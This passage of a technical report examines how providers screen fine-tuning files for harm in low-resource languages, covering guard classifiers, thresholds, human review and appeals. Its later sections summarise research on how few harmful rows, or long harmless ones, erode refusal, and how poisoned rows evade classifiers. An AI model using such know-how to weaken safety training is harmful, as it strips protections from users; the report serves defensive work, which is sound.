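| General harm | 85.8 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 83.0 |
| General and cultural | 85.4 | 84.3 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| General, cultural and jailbreaks | 84.6 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 82.9 |

The joint model is slightly better on average with every mix, and one model is easier to maintain than eleven. If all the models were tested on the same questions, the cultural and jailbreak examples did not raise the averages. Bramhecha and colleagues credit the jailbreak examples with a gain of about two points, but that figure compares one model's scores on different parts of the test. They also report a score of 88.0 on requests for the final model in their main results, but do not explain why the detailed results for the same mix average 84.6.

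IndicGuard, which builds on the dataset of *CultureGuard* (2025), beat that guard by about six points on both requests and answers. IndicGuard had an advantage because the test came from the same translation process as its training data. In six languages absent from training, its scores on requests ranged from 83.9 in Nepali to 75.3 in Konkani.

The team also reports no false alarms on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed to reveal them. This result should be disregarded because XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, but the published percentages add up only if the team counted 449 prompts as harmful and one as harmless. The reported 41% miss rate on harmful prompts is unreliable for the same reason.

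FanarGuard, the Arabic and English guard by Fatehkia and colleagues, gives each answer one score for safety and another for agreement with norms widely held in Arab societies. For example, an answer that calls frog meat a delicacy may be safe but conflict with those norms. Four language models rated the training examples from 1 to 5 on both scales, and the guard learned to predict the ratings. On five safety tests, the 2-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 84 in English and 82 in Arabic. WildGuard, trained only on English data, scored 86 in English but 57 in Arabic. PolyGuard's best version scored 83 in Arabic without any specifically Arab data, so multilingual training was enough for general harms.

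The cultural score has a clearer benefit. On 1,448 answers to culturally sensitive questions, the 4-billion-parameter version of the guard differed from the average human rating by 0.79 points, compared with 0.91 for the prompted language models. Individual raters differed from their colleagues' average by 0.80, but on a second measure of agreement, they agreed with one another more than the guard agreed with them.

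A provider should be careful about blocking a file on a cultural score. FanarGuard's topics include gender roles, minority representation and politics, and its developers chose not to account for differences within Arab societies. A low score can mean that an answer is unpopular, not that it breaks the provider's policy. FanarGuard scores safety separately, so a provider can ignore the cultural score or use it only to choose rows for human review.

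Teams that lack local examples can generate some, but the labels need checking. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) generated harmful prompts with local references, along with harmless counterparts, in dozens of languages. In 11 of those languages, safety experts who were native or fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. A classifier trained on such data could learn to pass text that speakers of the language consider harmful. It also makes sense to keep a large part of any small dataset for testing. *HaloGuard 1.0* held back 10% of the data in large languages and up to 70% in the languages with the least data.

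### A small model that reasons before it labels

A reasoning classifier writes out an analysis before it gives a verdict. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, trained one called ConsistentGuard from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with only 1,000 labelled English examples. A much larger model, DeepSeek V3, first wrote an analysis for each example, given the correct label, and the small model learned to imitate it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct labels, analyses close to a target length L*, and varied wording. The added rewards for length L and for the share p of repeated three-word sequences were:

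sin(πL / 2L*) + [sin(π(p − 2) / 2) + 1]

The first term is highest when the length equals the target, and the second falls from 1 to 0 as repetition increases. In the last stage, the team translated the examples into five languages and looked for those the model got right in one language and wrong in another. The team then trained the model to prefer the successful analysis, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier output on the examples it had got right.

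Chen and colleagues tested each stage on 100 harmful requests. The numbers of misses below are calculated from their F1 scores.

| Version | English | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 6 | 33 | 47 |
| Standard reasoning training | 1 | 23 | 24 |
| With rewards for length and variety | 6 | 19 | 19 |
| With alignment between languages | 4 | 19 | 18 |

Reasoning more than halved the number of harmful requests missed in Bengali, while aligning the languages made almost no difference. The test set contains no harmless requests, so we can't tell from it whether reasoning also raised false alarms. On two larger tests that include harmless text, alignment raised scores by at most 1.3 points in Hindi and Bengali.

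The next table gives F1 on those two tests, averaged over harmful and harmless text. GuardReasoner is another 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard, trained on 127,600 examples.

| Guard | OpenAI test: English | Hindi | Bengali | ToxicChat: English | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConsistentGuard (3B) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 72.1 | 84.3 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| GuardReasoner (3B) | 74.9 | 72.1 | 70.5 | 84.2 | 78.5 | 73.9 |
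| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79.7 | 78.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 | 66.9 | 66.5 |

ConsistentGuard does well for a classifier trained on so little data, but on ToxicChat it scores almost 11 points higher in English than in Bengali, compared with a gap of fewer than five points for Llama Guard 3. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning can widen the gap between languages. Reasoning also slows the classifier, which has to write an analysis for every row.

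The model's analysis can be wrong even when its label is right. In the team's own example, a user asks how to set up a tent, and the model describes this as a request for a workout routine before correctly calling it harmless. Such an analysis could easily mislead a reviewer who cannot read the original language.

### A large general model as judge

A provider can also skip training and prompt a large general model to label each row according to the provider's written policy. In the African-language test by Abdullahi and colleagues, models that apply written rules did much better than guards with fixed categories. This approach suits a provider whose policy differs from the one a guard was trained on, but running a large model on every row costs more than running a small classifier.

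In *Translate, then Detect*, Llama 3.1 8B was a poor judge. Translating the text and using a simple English classifier was more accurate in six of seven lower-resource languages. That Llama model is small and dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

GPT-4o did better in the study by Nawal and colleagues. Its rating on a five-point scale matched a native speaker's for 85% of answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. No native speakers checked its ratings in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. The team could only compare those ratings with ratings of translations and with other models' ratings, and models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes studies in which models agreed only moderately or poorly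 with people, and less in some low-resource languages.

A general model is therefore most useful as a check on the classifier. If the two label a row differently, or the general model labels the row and its translation differently, the row is a good candidate for human review.

### Matching the remedy to the provider's resources

The table suggests where a provider could start, depending on what it has for the language in question.

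| What the provider has | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A good translation system | Translate the request and the answer, then classify both the translation and the original | Slang and implied harm disappear in translation |
| Native speakers, but few labelled rows | Ask them to label a test set, then use it to compare the other remedies | They can read only a small share of the rows |
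| Labelled rows in the language | Train one guard on these and related languages, and keep some rows for testing | The guard learns the labellers' policy, including their mistakes |
| Labelled rows only in large languages | Use transfer as in CREST, or train a small reasoning classifier | Misses can rise sharply in some languages |
| None of these | Ask a large general model to apply the written policy, with a multilingual classifier as a second check | Nobody can measure the miss rate, so a pass is weak evidence that a row is harmless |

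## Setting the threshold and deciding on flagged files

A provider should measure a classifier's miss rate and false alarm rate in each language before setting its threshold. That takes at least 200 harmful rows and many more harmless ones, which native speakers should write or check. The two rates help the provider decide whether to drop the flagged rows, reject the file or ask a speaker to read part of it. In some languages, current classifiers separate harmful from harmless text little better than chance. No threshold can fix that, so the provider also needs a policy for rows it cannot judge.

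### Building the test set

A provider can measure its screen in one language as follows.

1. Collect harmless rows like those that customers send in this language, and harmful rows for every category in the policy.
2. Ask native speakers to write the rows, or to correct translated ones.
3. Give each harmful row a harmless counterpart on the same subject and in similar words.
4. Keep each request together with its answer. A harmful request followed by a refusal belongs with the harmless rows.
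5. Have three speakers label every row separately, and record where they disagree.
6. Include every script that people use for the language, as well as mixed-language text, and count the errors for each separately.
7. Run the whole screen, including language identification, and report both error rates with the number of rows behind each.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) followed much of this procedure for ten African languages, including Oromo, Shona and Wolof. A language model wrote scenarios set in a particular country, then two harmful and two harmless requests for each scenario, so that only the intent differed. Three native speakers judged whether each scenario was realistic and true to the local culture, and three labelled each request. Google Translate translated the texts into the African languages, and speakers corrected the translations. This produced about 1,000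 test requests per language.

The dataset also contains answers, but only good ones, with refusals for the harmful requests and help for the harmless ones. A provider can therefore use it to test whether a screen wrongly flags the refusals that a conscientious team includes in its file. To measure the miss rate, the provider would have to add harmful answers.

A test is less reliable if no speaker of the language has checked the labels. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model gave harmful answers to six of the 25 Yoruba requests in one group (24%), but a machine had labelled the answers and no Yoruba speaker had checked them.

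Human labeling is practical because only the test set needs it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the team behind the open model Apertus had volunteers label a representative sample of its fine-tuning data. The team compared several classifiers on this sample, then used the chosen one to label the full dataset.

### How certain the result is

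Suppose the screen catches 160 of 200 harmful rows, a recall of 80%. Another 200 rows would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval shows the range of true recall that fits the result:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of harmful rows, p is the share of them caught, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 74% to 85%. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, or 16 rows caught, it runs from 58% to 92%.

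The more familiar formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when a screen makes no mistakes in a small test. If the screen catches all 20 harmful rows, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if perfect recall were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the formula for this reason. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on small samples and recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results.

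Measuring false alarm rates takes larger samples because the rates have to be low. If a classifier flags 2 of 200 harmless rows, its measured rate is 1%, but the confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. In a file of 10,000 harmless rows, that could mean about 30 to 360 false flags. With 20 flags among 2,000 rows, the interval narrows to 0.6–1.5%.

These intervals assume the rows are independent. Test writers often produce many rows from one template by changing a name or a group, and a classifier tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. Two hundred rows from 20 templates can therefore carry much less information than 200 separately written ones.

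Comparing languages requires more care, because chance alone will make one of them look worst. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 cases per language, the best and worst differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, and with 400 cases by 4.6 points. They recommend shuffling the results between languages many times to see how large a gap chance would produce. They calculate that about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language that is ten points worse than the rest, while detecting a five-point difference takes about 800. A provider needs this many cases for each error rate, and again for each category of harm it wants to compare.

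### Why one error rate is not enough

Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open systems on hate speech in eleven languages, using cases that native-speaking experts had written or checked. The harmful cases express hate without slurs or insults. The harmless ones resemble hate, for example because they quote it to object to it. The table shows the results for two guard models in three of the languages.

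| Language | Qwen3Guard (8B): harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard (8B): hate missed | PolyGuard (7B): harmless flagged | PolyGuard (7B): hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi, romanised | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both guards flagged the fewest harmless cases in romanised Hindi, but they also missed the most hate in it. A report that gave only false alarms would therefore make Hindi speakers look the best treated. In the extreme case, a keyword list in the same test flagged no romanised text because its Hindi entries were in Devanagari, so its false alarm rate was 0% and its miss rate was 100%.

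A guard can make both kinds of error in the same language. PolyGuard flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed almost three times as much hate in Arabic as in any other language except Hindi. Arabic speakers would have more of their ordinary speech blocked and get less protection from abuse.

The Arabic and Hindi cases were not unusually hard for people. Individual native speakers scored 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, averaged over harmful and harmless cases. But both guards gave a harmful case a higher score than a harmless one only 59% of the time in Arabic and 54% in Hindi (guessing would give 50%). In English, they did so 84% and 87% of the time.

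These figures don't estimate error rates on customers' files, because the harmless cases are deliberately difficult and the developers built the guards to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech in general. All three authors also have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops a kind of detection system the paper favours, though they tested only open systems on public data.

### A threshold for each language

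A single threshold can produce very different false alarm rates across languages, because a classifier may score harmless text higher in one language than in another. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) describes a way to set a separate threshold for each language when detecting watermarks in machine-written text, using only examples without the watermark. A harm screen could do the same with harmless rows. To allow a false alarm rate of 1% with 2,000 harmless rows in a language, the provider sorts their scores and puts the threshold between the 20th and 21st highest. The provider should then measure the rates of false alarms and missed harmful rows on other data, since the threshold will fit the rows used to set it slightly too well.

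This method makes false alarm rates similar across languages, but not miss rates. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier might catch 80% of harmful rows in one language and 20% in another. Lowering the threshold for the second language would catch more harmful rows but also cause more false alarms.

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) shows how separate thresholds shift work to people. Vangala and Navya trained a simple classifier to sort news by topic in 16 African languages and to pass uncertain articles to a person. With one threshold for all languages, 79.5% of its automatic labels in Somali were right. A threshold fitted to Somali raised this to 94.4%, but it also raised the share of Somali articles passed to a person from 9.5% to 42.9%.

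One or two hundred labelled examples per language were enough to set those thresholds, provided they resembled the text the classifier would later see. In a second test, on tweet sentiment, thresholds set for 90% reliability reached only 79.8% in Moroccan Arabic when the labelled tweets came from a different part of the dataset.

Vangala and Navya limit wrong labels to 10% of all texts. A harm screen cannot use this target directly, because if 1% of rows are harmful, a screen that passes everything is wrong only 1% of the time and meets the target. The provider has to set separate error limits for harmful and harmless rows, so it needs one or two hundred harmful examples, not just that many in total.

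Setting a separate threshold for each language also leaves reviewers with more work in some languages than in others. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, had three commercial classifiers identify what the user wanted in the same 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages. They accepted an answer automatically if the classifier's confidence was at least 0.9. One classifier correctly understood a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, so only the English answer was accepted. When they instead gave each language its own threshold, aimed at the same 5% error rate, the share of requests handled automatically was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages.

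Translating the requests into English narrowed the gap at the 0.9 threshold to about one point, but English still led when each language had its own threshold. Although none of these classifiers screened for harm, a harm screen that sends low-confidence rows to a person is likely to have the same problem.

A provider could avoid a fixed cut-off by giving suspicious rows less weight in training. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that learns a weight for each row during training, and argues that misjudging a single row then matters less. The model trained this way fully refused 21.2% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, so honest customers could still be worse off.

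### Dropping rows or rejecting the file

A provider can remove flagged rows and train on the rest, or refuse the whole file, as Microsoft does. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* guide describes removing training images that show people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to tell people from programs) and training on the others.

Microsoft's service skipped faulty image rows but refused the whole file once it had skipped more than 200, according to an error message quoted by Hassan K (2025), a customer. The service had rejected most of the skipped rows because it did not recognise them as images, not because of their content.

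The better rule depends on the classifier's recall. For example, if a file has 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful rows, a classifier with a 1% false alarm rate will falsely flag about 100 harmless rows, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10. The table compares this file at two levels of recall with a file that contains only the harmless rows.

| | No harmful rows | 80% recall | 20% recall |
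|---|---|---|---|
| False flags | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful rows flagged | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| All flags | 100 | 180 | 120 |
| Harmful rows left after dropping | 0 | 20 | 80 |

At 80% recall, the file has 180 flags, eight standard deviations more than a harmless file normally has. At 20% recall, it has 120, only two standard deviations more. If the provider rejects every file of this size with more than 130 flags, it will reject one or two in a thousand harmless files. It will catch almost every file like this one at 80% recall, but only about one in six at 20%.

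Dropping the flagged rows lets an honest customer's job go ahead and removes about 1% of their data. But the model still trains on the harmful rows that the screening classifier missed, and some customers cannot spare the rows they lose. Ayala (2025) reports in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that Microsoft's scan flagged 70 rows for violence in a dataset for training a classifier, and that those rows were essential to that classifier.

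Nobody seems to have measured how much damage 20 or 80 harmful rows do among 10,000 harmless ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that five harmful rows among 100 cut a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from above 90% to 10% or less, but those rows were 5% of the file, while 20 and 80 rows would be about 0.2% and 0.8%. A provider that drops rows should therefore test the finished model, regardless of its classifier's recall.

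The calculation above is optimistic because it treats false alarms as independent, when real errors come in clusters. Rows in one file often share a system prompt, a topic or a set phrase, and the classifier may react to all of them in the same way. If the harmless rows came in groups of 25 that the classifier always flagged or passed together, the file would still average 100 false flags, but the count would typically vary by about 50 either way. Even the 80 extra flags at 80% recall could then easily be due to chance.

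Errors also cluster by language, which matters more. A classifier with a 1% false alarm rate across all languages may have a 10% rate in one of them. An honest team whose 10,000 rows are all in that language would get about 1,000 flags, far more than the harmful file in the table. A limit of 130 would block that team every time, and so would any other limit strict enough to stop the harmful file. The provider has to compare the number of flags in a file with the number it expects for that language, script and file size.

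Reading a sample of the flagged rows reveals more than counting them. In the file with 20% recall, one flagged row in six is harmful. A speaker of the language who read 30 flagged rows at random would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one harmful row, even though the total of 120 flags looks almost normal. In the honest team's file, the speaker would find none among the 1,000. This check takes perhaps half an hour and works even when errors cluster, but it requires a reviewer who knows the language.

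### When honest customers are blocked

A false alarm rate of 10% is plausible even in English. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI's public classifier flagged 10.75% of an ordinary English dataset of chatbot answers, including a passage that begins "Death is a funny thing". The researchers had hidden harmful training data in 1% of the rows, and the classifier flagged none of those rows. Dropping the flagged rows would therefore have left all the harmful ones in the file, and rejecting the file for its many flags would have been correct only by accident.

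Developers' forums contain many complaints about rejected files. These complaints describe what a rejection is like for the customer, but they cannot be used to estimate how often providers reject files by mistake.

- In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic who classifies political discourse reports that OpenAI blocked a file containing some crude language and political debate.
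- Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes a rejection for violence on Microsoft's service that did not say which rows were at fault. The data included scenes from films and television.
- A customer in *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* reports removing every row that OpenAI's public classifier flagged, which left 6% of the data, and being rejected again.

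One thread shows why such reports need caution. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, the customer wguo6358 complained that OpenAI had wrongly rejected almost 80% of a set of industrial images, but later noticed that the images accidentally included human faces, which OpenAI does not allow. Another customer in the thread put the false alarm rate at about 0.5%.

None of these customers mentions working in a low-resource language. A team that does would also get no explanation and would be less likely to find the cause, because the public classifiers it might use to check its file are also less accurate in its language. It may also have no other text to replace what it removes.

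### Rows the provider cannot judge

A pass or a flag means little when the classifier performs near chance in the row's language or the provider has never tested it there. Vangala and Navya's sentiment classifier was not trained on Oromo or Tigrinya, and the labels it assigned automatically were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing among the three labels. With thresholds fitted to the two languages, it sent at least 95% of the tweets to a person.

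**Refusing the rows** takes little effort and keeps unread text out of the model. It is defensible for a provider that has no speakers of the language and no means of testing the result. But it shuts out everyone who writes the language, including the teams most likely to improve how models handle it. It also gives nobody a reason to collect the test rows that would allow the provider to end the exclusion, and some customers will train an open model instead.

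**Sending the rows to a speaker** is the only option in which somebody understands the text before training, and Sabadin and colleagues recommend it for uncertain cases in poorly served languages. The reviewer's labels can also be used later to improve the test set. The main objection is the time it takes. At a minute per row, reading a file of 5,000 rows takes 83 hours. Reading a random sample of 300 takes five hours, but if the reviewer finds nothing harmful, the 95% interval for the harmful share still extends to 1.3%, or about 60 rows in the file. Sampling therefore finds files with a lot of harmful text but can miss those with a few dozen harmful rows.

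Speakers also disagree about what is harmful. In the hate speech tests, French annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful. One reviewer's opinion is therefore a weak basis for blocking a file, but adding a second reviewer doubles the cost of review. Customers may object to strangers reading their data, particularly if it contains medical or legal conversations.

Reading harmful text can distress reviewers, and in a small language the same few people may have to read all of it. Azime and colleagues paid their annotators more than the average daily wage in their countries, obtained written consent, and provided training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) describes volunteers who knew beforehand that they would see hostile prompts and could stop at any time. A provider that employs reviewers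 should at least let them stop at any time without losing pay, and should use the classifier to remove the plainly harmful rows before review.

**Training on the rows and testing the model more thoroughly** serves honest customers and checks the model's behaviour, which is what the provider cares about. The provider has to pay for the training before it knows whether it can release the model. This option reduces the need for speakers of the customer's language, but someone still has to judge the model's answers in that language. Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger.

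Freezing certain layers of the model, so that fine-tuning can't change them, may reduce the risk from accidental harm. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports that in the experiment with five harmful rows among 100, freezing kept refusal at 74% to 92% while the model still learned the customer's task. With 15 harmful rows, refusal fell to 8% to 14%. Freezing therefore offers some protection against a careless customer, but a malicious one can defeat it by adding more harmful rows.

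**Limiting deployment** means releasing the model only for a stated purpose, to a small group of users, or with closer monitoring. This suits a known customer with a narrow use, such as a clinic that wants to answer questions about appointments. It offers less protection against a customer who wants the harmful answers for their own use, and monitoring relies on classifiers that may perform as poorly in the language as the screen does.

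Limited access can also favour well-known customers. In the discussion of rejected images, someone who appears to work at OpenAI mentions a "trust tier" in which the company reviews partners' intended uses, large and small (*Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*). A volunteer group working on Twi may have a good purpose but no contract, legal department or contact at the provider. A provider that uses such a tier for low-resource languages should accept evidence that these groups can supply, such as a description of the data's source and the name of someone who will answer questions.

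For most files from honest teams, it is most reasonable to have a speaker of the language review a sample and then to test the trained model. Refusal makes sense where the provider can do neither, and limited deployment makes sense where the review or the test leaves doubt.

### Reasons and appeals

A customer whose file is blocked needs to know what to fix. Microsoft names the category of harm, which helps little when the file has thousands of rows. In the thread about rejected images, the apparent OpenAI employee said the company had first kept its messages vague to prevent abuse. The employee also said it could not identify skipped rows unless they caused it to block the whole file. The concern about abuse is fair, since a malicious customer could use detailed feedback to learn what the classifier misses.

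The same secrecy makes the screen's errors in low-resource languages hard to discover. A compromise is to tell the customer which language the screen detected, which categories it flagged and how many rows it flagged, and to include a few of those rows. If the screen has mistaken Twi for another language, the customer can see that immediately. A few flagged rows reveal much less about what the classifier misses than a verdict on every row would.

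It is unclear whether customers can appeal when a file is blocked. OpenAI says in its *Usage policies* that it will work to put things right if it has enforced a policy by mistake, and a November 2025 copy of the page links to an appeals process (OpenAI). But a developer whose file for a therapy assistant was blocked wrote that there was apparently no way to appeal (*Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*). The developer may have overlooked the process, or it may not cover training files.

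An appeal is useful only if someone who knows the language reads the disputed rows, and that person should not be the one who made the first decision. Running the same classifier again will repeat its mistake. The provider should record the share of flags that reviewers overturn in each language. A high share is a reason to raise the threshold or improve the classifier. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that the flags are correct, because customers who cannot tell why they were blocked may give up.

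## Rows that look harmless but weaken refusal

Even a harm classifier that made no mistakes would pass some files that make a model less safe, because ordinary, helpful rows can weaken refusal. How much they weaken it depends on the model, the language of the rows and the language in which people later use the model. Some newer filters use the model's internal activity instead of the text to find such rows. The best multilingual results so far come from discarding four-fifths of the data, and the method is least developed for languages with little text.

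### Why the text does not show the risk

Qi and colleagues found that ordinary training weakened refusal in both Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama-2's violation rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after one pass through Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. A better classifier may not help with rows that look harmless. GPT-4 recognised all of the team's openly harmful rows but flagged none of the ten obedience rows.

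In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the internal activity of Llama 3 8B. They measured how clearly that activity separates harmful from harmless requests, and how far it tends towards answering instead of refusing. After training on harmless data, the two kinds of request were still separated, but the activity tended much further towards answering. This is plausible, since nearly every row in an ordinary file pairs a request with a helpful answer.

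The damage builds up unevenly during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly rows and tracked how far its weights moved in the direction that harmful training would have taken them. The weights moved quickly at first, while the model's score on a safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4. They then moved more slowly, yet the score dropped below 1. A provider that tests a model after a short trial run could therefore miss most of the damage from the full run. Larger files also did more harm, with the score ending at 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca rows and at −0.3 after 50,000.

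Some rows weaken refusal far more than others. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked the rows of Alpaca by risk, using a method explained below. Among the 1,000 riskiest rows for each of three models, 516 to 872 had answers set out point by point, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000 in the whole set. The answers in the riskiest rows were also about two and a half times as long as usual. They suggest that models tend to refuse briefly, so long, structured answers train them out of refusing. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that open-ended questions with long answers do the most damage.

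Many customers want long, well-organised answers. A health charity's ten-point explanation of how to store insulin is one example, and it contains nothing a harm classifier should flag.

### The same rows in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how the language of harmless rows changes their effect. They had a language model write 1,000 English rows modelled on Dolly and checked by hand that none touched on harmful subjects. They machine-translated the rows into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

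The team fine-tuned six small models on each language, two each from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Three runs per combination, two lengths of training, some extra settings and the six original models brought the total to 357 models. The team gave each model 440 harmful requests in English and, if it had been trained on another language, the same requests in that language. Native speakers had corrected the translated requests. The team translated the answers back into English, and an automatic grader classified each answer as complying or not.

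The table shows violation rates for the smaller model of each family, before and after one pass through the rows in three of the languages.

| Model | Trained on | English requests: before | After | Requests in the training language: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B) | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | – | – |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
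| Llama 3.2 (1B) | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | – | – |
| | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | – | – |
| | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

All versions of a row have the same content, so an ideal harm classifier would label them all harmless, but their effects differ widely. The Hindi rows raised Gemma's violation rate on English requests by 47 percentage points and lowered Qwen's by the same amount. They raised Llama's rate on English requests and lowered it on Hindi ones.

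Testing a model in English can miss weakened refusal in other languages, as it did with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model's English violation rate hardly changed after training on English and generally fell after training on other languages. But after training on Portuguese, the model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

A lower violation rate can mean that training damaged the model as a whole. This probably happened to the small Qwen model, which also answered fewer harmless requests after training. When the team extended training to five passes, many models' violation rates fell to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working properly.

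The strength of the training matters too. The team used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additions to them. When the team gave these additions a quarter of the weight, training on Portuguese raised Gemma's rate on English requests to 36.8% instead of 72.0%. The rate on Portuguese requests still rose from 17.7% to 42.5%. Qi and colleagues had found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. A provider can therefore reduce the problem, but not remove it, by limiting the settings that customers may choose.

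### Irish, and why exam scores are no guide

Training the small Gemma model on any of the languages except Irish sharply increased its compliance with harmful requests, both in English and in the training language. The Irish result may reflect poor translation rather than the size of the language. Native speakers checked a tenth of the translated rows in each language and found 17% of the Irish ones inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

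The answers were also harder to grade. Translation back into English preserved the meaning of only 74% of the checked answers in Irish and in Tagalog, compared with at least 91% in the other languages. The model may have learned less from garbled rows, or the grader may have misjudged garbled answers. A file written by Irish speakers could have a stronger effect than this one.

Irish is also the only language in the experiment that clearly has little digital text. It is at level 2 on a 0-to-5 scale of language resources, and the others are at level 3 or above. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about languages at levels 0 and 1.

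Hawkins and colleagues also checked whether changes in general ability could explain the changes in safety. Across training languages, higher scores on a short set of exam questions went with more compliance in the small Gemma model and less in the small Llama model. In most of the other models, compliance generally fell while ability held steady or improved. A customer therefore can't rely on good exam scores to show that a model is still safe.

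The size of the change inside the model was also a poor predictor of how much the violation rate would change. In five of the six models, training on English shifted the internal boundary between harmful and harmless requests the most, yet the English-trained versions often had violation rates closest to the original model's.

In a smaller trial, the team trained three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on the English and Hindi rows, using the gentler setting. Llama 3.1 8B then complied with more harmful requests in English, especially when trained on English, while the two Qwen models complied with fewer. The model families therefore still differ at this size, but two languages are too few to show how much the choice of language matters in larger models.

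### Teaching a model a new language

The models in that experiment officially support all nine languages. A team working on a smaller language may first have to teach the model the language. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) did this with Newari, a language of Nepal with very little digital text, and with two invented languages. They trained five versions of a Llama 3 model on about 52,000 harmless rows. All five gave harmful answers more often in the new language than in English. A smaller trial on a commercial OpenAI model suggested the same pattern.

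The study is a reason to test such models carefully, but it doesn't reliably estimate the damage. It used only about 100 harmful requests, so a difference of ten percentage points could be due to chance. The main results don't include a score for the model before training, so we can't tell how many of the harmful answers the training caused. The rows were machine translations, another language model graded the answers, and one table contradicts the text that describes it.

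Honest teams face the same difficulty. *BYOL* (2026) describes a way to adapt models to low-resource languages. It reports that merging (combining the weights of several models) helps preserve a model's English behaviour on bias and toxicity, but its developers think merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety in several languages.

### Scoring rows from inside the model

A provider can also look at how the model processes a row. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and the numbers each layer produces are its internal activity. LARF, a method by Li, Li and colleagues, uses the internal activity of a single layer.

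The method first finds the layer that most affects refusal. It scales each layer's weights slightly up or down, counts how often the model refuses 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as ones about killing time, and picks the layer where this count changes most. It then averages the activity in that layer over 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and separately over the same requests with refusals. A row gets a high score if its activity in that layer is closer to the first average than to the second.

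Training Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 Alpaca rows that the method scored highest raised its violation rate from 3.5% to 39%. The rate was 18.5% after training on 1,000 random rows and 0% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scored rows.

In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the layers that matter for refusal differ between languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 mattered in many languages, but layers 12 to 14 stood out in Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 in Dutch. Their filter, MMSAFE, therefore combines several layers.

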